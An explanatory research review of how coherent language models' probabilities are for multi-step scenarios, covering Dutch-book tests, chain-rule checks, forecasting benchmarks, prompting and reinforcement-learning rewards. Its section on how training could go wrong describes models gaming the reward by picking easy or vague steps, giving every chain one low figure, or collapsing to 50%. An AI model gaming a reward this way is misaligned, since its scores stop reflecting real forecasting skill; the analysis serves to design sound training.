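Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a 40% chance and no rain a 70% chance. If these probabilities are used as prices for $1 bets, someone who sells both bets collects $1.10 and pays out exactly $1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that makes money in every case is called a *Dutch book*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists against a set of probabilities exactly when they are incoherent. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that researchers can therefore test a model's coherence using only its answers and the logical relations between the events, without waiting to see what happens.

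Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, did this with stock prices. They showed each model the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. The four basic ranges can be combined into 14 events. Each question went to a separate session, so the model couldn't see its other answers. Andrews and Sarkar then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked.

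In one case, the model gave a 40% chance to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to a return in either range. The first two add up to only 78.33%. If each bet pays a third of a dollar when it wins, a bettor who buys the two separate bets and sells the combined one makes 1.1 cents whatever the stock does. The profit also measures how far the answers are from being consistent. Here, they would be consistent if each moved by 1.1 percentage points.

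Among the 15 models, the average profit across 100 cases ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models also tended to have better Brier scores (rank correlation 0.91), though the scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

Asking about two stocks or two days together made the answers less coherent, even when the number of questions stayed the same. Irrelevant remarks from the user, such as mentioning coffee that morning or a phone battery at 70%, also made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less coherent. The worst remarks were that the user felt optimistic and that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%", which raised the profit as much as tenfold. A user's optimism might conceivably be evidence about a stock, but it doesn't justify contradictory answers.

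This experiment used only GPT-OSS-120B, which was already the most coherent of the 15 models. Even at ten times the usual level, its profit was only about 2 cents per dollar, far less than Mistral's with no remarks. The result is a good reason to control for irrelevant detail in other tests, but it doesn't show that a stray remark ruins a forecast.

A drawback of using the Dutch-book profit for chains is that it measures differences in percentage points. If a model gives a chain 2% when its own steps multiply to 0.2%, the answer is ten times too high, but betting against it earns less than 2 cents per dollar. Many scenarios have probabilities this low, so a test for chains should measure the ratio between the two numbers instead.

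### Chains of two and three events

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models' forecasts followed ten rules of probability, including the chain rule for two events and for three. In the three-event version, a model separately gave the probability of A, of B given A, of C given both, and of all three happening. The first three answers should multiply to the fourth. The researchers took their basic questions from forecasting sites and news articles, and used GPT-4o to combine related ones into sets.

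A set of answers counted as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed three of the checks.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 24% | 23% |
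| Chain rule, two events | 41% | 66% |
| Chain rule, three events | 30% | 54% |

The first check includes the conjunction rule, which o1-mini failed less often than either version of the chain rule. This supports the suspicion that a model can do fairly well on conjunctions and still make the product error. o1-mini is now two years old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

Models that violated the chain rule less also tended to forecast more accurately. Across the models, violations of the two-event rule had a correlation with the Brier score (where lower is better) of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on news questions. For the three-event rule, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.75. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, they were 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few models, and that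 better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

Making a model more consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers to agree. This made the forecaster more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the same ten checks on a small model before and after training it to forecast. Violations of the "A and B" limits fell by 75%, but violations overall fell by only 15%, and the model became less consistent on events and their opposites. Good results on simpler checks may not carry over to chains, so a test for chains has to include questions about chains.

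The "logical chain score" in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent when one statement implies another. For example, a model shouldn't assign a higher probability to bitcoin exceeding $220,000 than to it exceeding $200,000. The name is misleading because the score doesn't test sequences of events.

ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of AI and human forecasters, once included questions about pairs of events. These made up 500 of the 1,000 questions in its first version (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *ForecastBench*). For each pair, a model had to give the probability that both events would happen, that only the first would, that only the second would, and that neither would.

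Models did much worse on the pairs. On single questions, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the best model 0.122. With pairs included, the scores were 0.076 and 0.130, so the gap roughly doubled. No human answered the paired questions. Karger and colleagues multiplied people's forecasts for the single events as if the events were unrelated, which probably made the human scores worse than if people had forecast the pairs themselves.

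The pairs seem to have disappeared since then. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) described rounds of 250 questions from datasets and 250 from forecasting sites, with no mention of pairs. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This result is important, but it covers only single events, and the comparison extrapolates from human forecasts made in 2024. It is unknown whether the same systems have caught up on combinations, where the models of 2024 were weakest.

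### Two ways to reach one probability

The most recent evidence is from *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), which uses the law of total probability to test seven models. Each model was given short records and asked questions about them in separate sessions. In one example, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from their past reports which newspapers are careful and which are careless. The correct probability that one of them, the *Vigoum Gazette*, is careful is 25.8%. The chance of closure is 11.4% if the *Gazette* is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so the overall chance must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. A model is coherent if its direct answer for the overall chance matches the figure its other answers imply, even if all of its answers are wrong.

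Potash measured the mismatch in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of an event's odds. Near 50%, a mismatch of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The second column of results covers the hardest questions, in which a claim had several parts that all had to be true and the evidence used words like "usually" instead of numbers.

| Model | Average mismatch | Claims with several parts, evidence in words |
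|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

Haiku's average mismatch was about 4.5 times GPT-6.1 Sol's. The best two models were within about two percentage points of coherence on average, which is good enough for most purposes. But all seven models did worse on the hardest group than they did on average. Scenarios resemble that group because they have several parts that must all happen and rarely come with numbers.

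On some sets of these many-part claims, Haiku and DeepSeek tended to give the whole claim a higher probability than their other answers implied, as a reader persuaded by a story would, while Gemini tended to give it a lower one. Because the models differed, we can't assume without testing that a model will overrate its own scenarios.

Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings, to separate unstable answers from consistent contradictions. GLM and Gemini had the same average mismatch, but GLM's varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of it. Gemini's mismatch stayed away from zero in all three wordings of many questions. Longer reasoning made no clear difference to coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens (roughly, words), and a model's answers were no more coherent on the wordings it reasoned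 about for longer.

### A test for scenarios

A researcher could combine these methods into a test for chains that a model writes itself. The model first writes a scenario that leads to some outcome. The researcher then turns the scenario's main claims into dated events that anyone could later check. For example, "The county welcomes the project" might become "the county board approves the application by the end of 2028". A person or a second model then checks that the events match the story.

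Suppose the scenario is about a rural county whose electricity use doubles because of AI. Separate sessions give the conditional probability of each step, shown here with invented figures:

| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company applies to build a data centre in the county by the end of 2027 | 80% | 80% |
| The county board approves it by the end of 2028 | 70% | 56% |
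| A utility signs a contract to supply its power by the end of 2029 | 60% | 34% |
| The data centre opens by the end of 2031 | 90% | 30% |
| The county uses at least twice as much electricity in 2032 as in 2026 | 50% | 15% |

Another session reads the story and the five events, and gives the probability that all five will happen. Suppose the answer is 40%. The gap between the two is

gap = ln(stated probability of the whole chain) − sum of ln(conditional probabilities)

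or ln(0.40) − ln(0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5), which is 0.97. A gap of zero means that the numbers agree, and a negative gap means that the whole chain got less than its steps imply. Raising *e* to the power of the gap turns it back into a ratio. Here the stated 40% is 2.6 times the product, which is 15.1%.

The contradiction also gives a bettor a sure profit. The bettor charges the model 40 cents for a bet that pays $1 if all five events happen, then puts 15.12 cents of that on the first step at the model's own price. If the first step happens, the bettor collects 18.9 cents and puts it all on the second step, and so on through the fifth. If every step happens, the last bet pays the $1 that the bettor owes the model. If any step fails, the bettor loses the 15.12 cents but owes nothing. Either way, the bettor keeps the other 24.88 cents.

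In one more session, the researcher asks the model how likely electricity use is to double for any reason. Suppose it answers 45%. This is more than the 40% it gave for the whole chain, so comparing the two numbers reveals no conjunction fallacy. But the researcher can also ask how likely the doubling is if at least one of the first four steps fails. If the model answers 10%, the law of total probability puts the probability of doubling at 0.151 + 0.698 × 0.10, or about 22%. The model's 45% is about twice what its other answers imply, so it has overrated the outcome as well as the chain.

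In the data-centre example, a board that approves the application probably has voters who want the jobs, which makes the later steps more likely. The conditional questions should therefore present the approval as something the model has learned, not as something an experimenter imposed on the county. Potash's wording does this well by asking the model to suppose that it has learned a fact from "a completely reliable check". Andrews also recommends giving the model the same role in every session, because a cautious adviser and an excited storyteller can't be expected to agree, even if one model plays both.

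The test requires asking for the step probabilities and the total in separate sessions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 stock events in one message, the incoherence almost vanished. A model that can see its five step probabilities can multiply them, or adjust them to fit the total it would have given anyway. Testing whether a model can do this would be useful, but it wouldn't show what answer users get when they ask only how likely the story is.

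### Controls

A gap of 0.97 could have many causes, and the researcher would need other versions of the test to separate them. The simplest control is a chain with all the probabilities stated, such as a set of spinners. The models in Potash's study made almost no errors on pure calculations. If a model multiplies stated probabilities correctly but has a large gap on its own scenario, the problem is in how it judges events rather than in its arithmetic.

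To test for vividness, a researcher could give the model the five events without the story in a separate session. If the model then assigns the chain 25%, the story accounts for a factor of 1.6 (from 25% to 40%), and combining the steps accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.65 (from 15% to 25%). If the story adds no relevant facts to the list, the factor of 1.6 directly measures the error due to the story. The researcher could also have the model judge a scenario written by another model, in case it assigns higher probabilities to its own.

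The length of the chain may matter too. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) studied bets on the American exchange Kalshi that pay only if several teams all win their separate games. These bets cost more than the product of the prices for the individual games, and the typical excess grew geometrically with the number of games. This happened even when individual games were priced accurately. Moshrefi attributes the excess to a markup on combined bets, so it doesn't prove that anyone misjudged the probabilities. But if a model's error grows in the same way, each step adds about the same amount to the gap, and dividing the gap by the number of steps makes long and short chains comparable. In the data-centre example this gives 0.19, or an excess of about 21% per step.

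A better test of length is to add a step that is almost certain, for example that the company still exists a month after it applies. A step with a probability of 99% barely changes the product. If the model's answer for the whole chain changes a lot, the model is responding to the number of steps or to the extra detail. Splitting one step into two, or merging two, would also test this.

Some sessions could list the events in reverse, since their order shouldn't affect the probability that they all happen. Other sessions could include one of Andrews and Sarkar's remarks about coffee or a phone battery. All the chains should be new, because Imperatrice and colleagues found that Jev always solved the original conjunction problem and never solved the edited one.

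Each question needs several wordings because small random errors accumulate when a researcher multiplies five answers. If each answer is typically off by about 10% in a random direction, the product is typically off by about 24%. A gap of 0.2 in one scenario is therefore weak evidence of a real mismatch, but an average gap of 0.2 over a hundred scenarios would be hard to explain by chance.

### Which number is wrong

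The gap shows that a model's probabilities are inconsistent, but not which of them are wrong. In the data-centre example, a gap of 0.97 could mean that the model's 40% for the whole chain was too high, which is the natural reading, or that its probabilities for the steps were too low. Suppose the true conditional probabilities are 90%, 85%, 80%, 95% and 70%. They multiply to about 41%, so the model's 40% was nearly right, but it underestimated every step by between 5 and 20 points, as in the multiple-stage fallacy.

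Potash could tell the two apart because every question had a known answer. When a model's answers clashed badly, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, while the figure calculated from the other answers was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek. Replacing a model's stated probability with the product of its steps would therefore help with some models and hurt with others. Across all questions, the calculated figure was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

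A large gap is still a useful warning, because in all seven models, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Potash notes that part of this is unavoidable, since when two answers to the same question differ widely, at least one must be far from the truth.

A gap of zero is weaker evidence, since all the numbers can be wrong together. Suppose the true probabilities are the ones in the table and the model overstates each by a tenth of its value, giving 88%, 77%, 66%, 99% and 55%. Few readers would object to any of these, but because 1.1⁵ is 1.61, their product is 61% too high, at 24% instead of 15%. If the model also gives the whole chain 24%, its gap is zero. If it gives the chain the correct 15%, its gap is −0.48, and it seems to underrate a chain that it has judged correctly. Andrews and Sarkar mention a more extreme case, a forecaster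 who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Those forecasts are useless, even though no Dutch book can be made against them.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that widely used measures of a model's confidence can look well calibrated and still break the rules of probability. Models were less confident on the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Common methods of improving calibration left these contradictions unchanged.

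### When a scenario counts as true

It can also be unclear what the probability of a scenario refers to. If the utility signs its contract in January 2030 instead of December 2029, the third step fails, but most people would say that the story came true. A model's answer of 40% may reflect an equally loose reading of "this scenario", and might be sensible on that reading. Dividing the 40% by the product for five exact events would then measure a difference in meaning rather than an error.

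The researcher should therefore fix a tolerance rule before asking any questions. The rule might allow each deadline to slip by a year, or count the scenario as true if at least four of the five events happen. The first option is easier to use, because the researcher can write the later deadlines into every question and the chain rule still applies. Under the second, the probability of the scenario is the product of the five step probabilities plus the probability of every sequence in which exactly one step fails, so the researcher also needs conditional probabilities for those sequences. Asking about the five exact events in some sessions and about "something like this story" in others would show how much of an apparent gap comes from a loose reading.

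The best way to find out which numbers are wrong is to use chains that finish within a few months and wait. Of 50 chains with figures like those in the table, about 8 should come true if the products are right and about 20 if the stated probabilities are right. That difference is large enough to see, provided the chains don't all depend on the same events. Checking the later steps individually would take longer, because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. On the model's own figures, only about 15 of the 50 chains would get far enough to test the fifth step.

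The gap between a model's stated probability and the one its chain implies can be measured at once, but for a scenario set in the 2030s, nobody can wait to learn the outcome. Andrews and Sarkar measured the coherence of forecasts for a single trading day up to ten years ahead, and Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that run until 2028. A model's record on short-range chains would help a reader judge its gap on a long-range one, but only if its errors are similar at both ranges. The 2028 questions could provide some early evidence of whether they are.

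## Prompting and training models to state the probability of a chain

If a model gives a chain a 40% probability when its own probabilities for the steps multiply to 15%, the easiest thing to try is a better prompt. Most of the evidence on prompts is about single events, and it isn't encouraging.

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 additions to a plain request for a probability. They gave four models from 2024 the same 100 forecasting questions and compared their Brier scores, where lower is better. The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227.

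| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Reason in frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
| Do a premortem (imagine a failure and explain it) | −0.008 |
| Analyse hypothetical scenarios | −0.007 |
| Take account of the scoring rule | +0.006 |
| Break the event into parts | +0.007 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

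Only the last two changes were statistically reliable, and both were for the worse. The prompt to reason in frequencies would have passed the usual significance test if it had been the only one tried, but among 37 prompts, one or two can be expected to pass by luck. In a second study, combinations of prompts didn't reliably help either, even with OpenAI's early reasoning models.

Instructing the model to imagine scenarios didn't raise the average forecast, which was 44.4% with the instruction and 45.3% without it. But a model can imagine an event happening in one question and not happening in another, so increases and decreases could have cancelled out.

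Telling a model how to reason can also make its answers less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar told GPT-OSS-120B to count how many past stock returns fell in each range, start from those proportions and then use its judgement, the guaranteed profit from betting against it rose sharply. When they did the counting themselves and put the results in the prompt, the profit fell. The equivalent for a chain is to ask for each step's probability separately and multiply the answers outside the model. This removes the product error but leaves any mistakes in the steps, so it may not make the answer more accurate, as Potash's results suggest.

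Another approach is to average several estimates, which can make people more accurate. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for five estimates with a weight on each. The tasks included conjunctions, such as whether a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. One model answered 2% when asked directly, and the weighted average of its five estimates was 1.925%. Of 45 tests planned in advance, 11 confirmed the predicted effect. Only one effect reached the minimum size that Jhang had decided would matter, and it was harmful. In a test of hindsight, GPT-OSS-120B became less sure of events that the prompt had just said had happened.

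In a later experiment, asking for weights raised three kinds of error by 2 to 4 percentage points, while using the weights in the average had almost no effect. Step-by-step arithmetic brought errors close to zero when the prompt supplied the figures, but this method is little help with a scenario about 2030, which comes without figures.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity while it answers. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on judgement tasks about base rates, anchoring, sunk costs and the status quo, but not conjunctions. The change cut the rate of biased answers by about 28%. However, it also lowered one of the two models' scores on tests of general ability by 19 percentage points, and random changes reduced bias almost as much. These results give little reason to expect that the method would improve the probabilities models give for chains.

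### Scoring a probability against what happened

Training is more promising than prompting. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. For forecasts, the score should come from a *proper scoring rule*, under which a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability.

The Brier score is proper. If an event has a true probability q and the model states f, the expected score is

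q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The first term on the right is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for misstating the probability. If a chain's true probability is 0.15, stating 0.15 gives an expected score of 0.1275. Stating 0.40 adds (0.40 − 0.15)², or 0.0625, for a total of 0.19.

We can observe whether a real chain happened, but not its true probability. If a chain with a true probability of 0.15 happens, an overconfident forecast of 0.40 has a squared error of 0.36, while the correct forecast has a squared error of 0.7225. The overconfident forecast therefore gets the higher reward. The correct forecast does better only on average over many chains.

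A bigger problem with the Brier score is that it barely penalizes errors on rare chains. Stating 0.01 for a chain with a true probability of 0.001 is a tenfold mistake, but it adds only 0.009², or about 0.00008, to the expected penalty. The *logarithmic score* is also proper and penalizes such mistakes more heavily. As a loss, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

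| True probability | Stated probability | Extra Brier loss | Extra logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 40% | 0.0625 | 0.149 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.0141 |

The Brier score penalizes the mistake in the first row about 770 times as much as the one in the second, while the logarithmic score penalizes it about 22 times as much. If a training set mixes ordinary questions with rare chains, a Brier reward will mostly improve forecasts on the ordinary questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 rare events, which happen 5% of the time, and 50 coin-flip events. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but learns nothing about the coin flips gets a Brier score of about 0.125, where lower is better. One who knows nothing about the rare events but improves somewhat on the coin flips does better,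 scoring about 0.1.

The logarithmic loss is infinite if an event happens after a forecast of zero, so developers set a floor on the probability, commonly 0.001. Below that floor, a forecast of one in 2,000 earns the same reward as one in a million. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes training for forecasting agents, notes that the logarithmic score with a floor is no longer strictly proper. Many long scenarios have compounded probabilities below 0.1%, and this reward can't distinguish good forecasts from very bad ones in that range.

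Scoring each step avoids much of this problem. Ten steps at 50% each have a combined probability of about 0.1%. A model that overestimated every step equally and put the chain at 1% would give each step about 63%. On the first step alone, that error adds 0.13², or about 0.017, to the expected Brier loss, around 200 times the 0.00008 it adds when only the whole chain is scored. Half of the chains also reach the second step, a quarter reach the third, and so on, and each step reached adds to the training signal. But scoring the steps doesn't check whether the model combines their probabilities correctly, so the whole chain still needs its own score.

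Training can push a model's forecasts away from the true probability even when it uses a proper score. Trainers often compare several attempts at one question and divide the differences in score by the spread of the scores. Suppose a chain has a true probability of 15%, and two attempts state 15% and 5%. In the 85% of cases where the chain fails, the 5% forecast scores better by 0.02. In the 15% where the chain happens, the 15% forecast scores better by 0.18, which is enough to put it ahead on average. Dividing by the spread makes both margins the same size, so the 5% forecast comes out ahead because it scores better more often, and training pushes the model's answer towards zero.

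### What training on outcomes has achieved

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) left out that division to keep the incentives of the original score. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, using only information available before each event, and tested it on 965 others. They repeated the training with five proper scoring rules.

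| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.186 | 11.0 points |
| Brier | 0.165 | 5.7 points |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 4.3 points |

Calibration error here is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Training with either reward roughly halved it. The difference between the two rewards is less certain, because small differences in performance varied when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training. About 28% of the test events happened, so we can learn little from these results about chains with a probability of one in a thousand.

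Earlier work supports the same conclusion. A model trained in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) was more accurate than OpenAI's o1 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, though it was probably 10 to 100 times smaller. It still did worse than the market. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains a model on questions that are still open and rewards it once the answers are known.

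In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, a model trained on open-ended questions became more accurate when a bonus for correct answers was added to the Brier score reward. Its Brier score didn't suffer, and it answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. The paper suggests that the Brier score alone does little to encourage the search for a good guess when the model's confidence is low, because being right then barely changes the score.

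*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a related method that rewards a model for correct answers and uses a Brier score to penalize inaccurate confidence. In the simplest version, a model that states 70% confidence gets 1 − 0.3², or 0.91, if its answer is right and 0 − 0.7², or −0.49, if it is wrong. With 20% confidence, the wrong answer would get −0.04.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) extends calibration to long texts by training the confidence a model gives to each claim. Even when each claim's confidence is calibrated, the probability that the whole text is true can be greatly overestimated. Suppose a model writes many texts, each with five claims, and each claim is true 80% of the time. All five claims could be true in 80% of the texts, if the errors all fall in the same texts, or in none of them, if every text contains one error. The calibration of the separate claims would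 be the same in both cases.

In all these experiments, the reward depended on one question, answer or claim at a time, and none of them scored whole chains. Training on single events may still help a little, though its effects on Paleka and colleagues' checks were mixed.

### Rewarding answers that agree

Models can be trained to give coherent probabilities without waiting to see whether the events happen. Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book as a penalty. Andrews and Sarkar suggest applying a coherence reward to groups of related questions, and rewarding intermediate reasoning that considers the related events. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make a more general case for coherence training in *Position*, arguing that several failures of language models all arise because training judges each output by itself and never compares a model's answers to different questions.

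Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained models this way. A simulated trader bets against pairs of answers, such as those to a statement and its negation, and the model loses reward when the trader can guarantee a profit. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 100%. A small model's totals were typically off by 47 percentage points before training and by less than one afterwards.

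Two of the first four runs ended badly, though. A model can be coherent by giving every statement 50%, or by giving confident answers that agree with one another but have little to do with the facts. Adding a Brier score on statements with known answers fixed most of this. Eight of ten runs then met the planned standard, and a ninth narrowly missed it. The method was less stable on a larger, 7-billion-parameter model.

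The results for conjunctions are the most relevant to scenarios. Dragonevskiy trained the first models only on pairs of answers and then tested them on conjunctions. The models' average inconsistency was 0.069, compared with 0.070 before any training. Training on simple pairs doesn't seem to make models more coherent on conjunctions, so a model that has to judge five-step stories probably needs training on chains.

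In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) compare a model's statements with its behavior. They trained a model to imitate 100 imaginary coins with different biases. It could produce realistic sequences of flips for a coin but often misstated how likely that coin was to land heads. They then rewarded it for stating a probability that predicted its own flips. On coins left out of this training, the R² between its stated probabilities and its flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match.

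Something similar might work for scenarios. A model could write 200 continuations of a story from the same point, and a program could count how many include the next step. If the company releases its AI system in 120 of them, the stated conditional probability should be near 60%. But how often an event happens in a model's stories may be a poor guide to how often it happens in the world, since events that keep the plot moving tend to be more common in stories. Training the model to match its stated probabilities to these counts could then carry the same bias into its forecasts.

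### A reward for whole chains

Nobody seems to have trained a model to judge the probability of whole chains. The published parts could fit together fairly simply. For each chain, a model states a probability P for the whole and a conditional probability c for each step. Its reward could be

−(P − y)² − sum of (c − z)² − λ(ln P − sum of ln c)²

Here y is 1 if the whole chain happened and 0 if it didn't. The second term includes only the steps whose earlier steps all happened, and z is 1 if such a step happened and 0 if it didn't. The third term penalises the gap between the stated probability of the whole chain and the product of the stated probabilities of its steps, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The three terms don't conflict, because stating the true probabilities gives both scores their best expected value and makes the gap zero. For rare chains, the logarithmic score could replace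 the first two terms.

The training would need chains with known results. News stories could supply short ones, such as a committee approving a bill, the full chamber passing it, and the president signing it within 90 days. Turtel and colleagues built more than 8,000 single questions from news articles, and linking such questions into chains seems feasible. Where the result isn't known yet, trainers could use market prices for the separate steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats market prices as the best available substitute for true probabilities.

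With simulated worlds, a model's forecast would not have to be judged against a single outcome, which depends partly on luck. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, pause a simulated city or strategy game, describe its state to a model, and replay it from that point 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happens in 150 replays, its probability is about 15%, and a trainer could reward the model for giving a probability close to that. But a chain with a probability of 0.1% would happen in only about one replay, and measuring its probability to within a tenth of its value would take about 100,000 replays. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) avoids replays by using text worlds whose probabilities can be calculated exactly, but building three of them took a lot of manual work.

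Lee and colleagues have so far used their simulations to test models, not to train them. They told models a new fact about how a strategy game would develop and asked for an updated forecast. When the fact mattered, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction about 90% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. None of the 24 models did better than a baseline that ignored the fact and used averages from other games. Models therefore seem to be weak at estimating conditional probabilities, even before they have to combine them.

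Scenarios the model writes itself could provide unlimited training data for the third term, which can be scored without outcomes. They would also be closer to what users ask for than a simulated city is. But the first two terms require outcomes, so they couldn't be scored if the training set contained only these scenarios.

### How the training could go wrong

A model that writes its own chains could get a better reward by choosing steps that are easier to forecast. An honest forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.24 for a step with a 60% chance, but only 0.0099 for one with a 99% chance. Training would therefore favour stories in which "discussions continue" and "companies remain interested in AI". It would also favour vague steps, because a lenient judge will nearly always count them as true. A person or another model should write the chains, or the reward should apply only to the forecasts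 and not to the writing. Trainers should also discard any step whose outcome two judges would disagree on.

The model could also learn to give every chain the same low probability. Suppose half of the training chains have a true probability of 5% and the other half 25%, and an untrained model gives them all 40%. Its expected Brier loss is 0.19. Learning to say 15% every time would lower the loss to 0.1275, while giving each chain its true probability would lower it only to 0.1175. Always saying 15% therefore achieves 86% of the possible improvement, and the model would look perfectly calibrated because 15% of the chains come true. The third term helps only if the model's step probabilities still vary from chain to chain. Testers should therefore check whether the model separates likely chains from unlikely ones, as well as whether its average is right.

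The third term can also do harm. In the data-centre example, the model could close the gap by lowering its 40% for the whole chain to 15%, or by raising the steps to 95%, 85%, 75%, 95% and 70%, which multiply to 40%. Either change earns the same reward for coherence. Pres and colleagues sometimes train only one side of a comparison and hold the other fixed, and a trainer could do the same here by fixing the step probabilities and adjusting only the total. But if the steps were too low, as in the multiple-stage fallacy, this would replace a good total with one that is too low. A trainer can tell which side should move only from the outcomes, so the first two terms need enough weight.

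Overcorrection may be the hardest of these problems to notice, because a model that gives low probabilities to dramatic stories looks sensible even when those probabilities are too low. In Lee and colleagues' simulated city, all 24 models overestimated the probability of rare events, with average forecasts between 5% and 30% for events that happened 1.5% of the time. This is partly a selection effect, since Lee and colleagues chose these questions because the events were rare, and a forecaster who couldn't know that would look too high. In the strategy game, the models' forecasts were again too high for rare events but too low for events with probabilities between 5% and 95%. The models with the lowest forecasts did best on the rare events and worse on the others. Training that simply lowered every forecast would have improved the results on rare events and worsened the rest.

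A training set for chains should therefore include some that are likely to happen, such as five steps at 97% each, which together have a probability of 86%. It should also include questions about outcomes that several routes can produce. A model trained to give long lists low probabilities might underrate those outcomes, as people did when they saw a small probability beside each kind of flea. Suppose training lowers a model's probability from 40% to 15% for both a five-step story and an outcome with twenty separate 2% routes. That would correct the estimate for the story but introduce an error in the estimate for the outcome.
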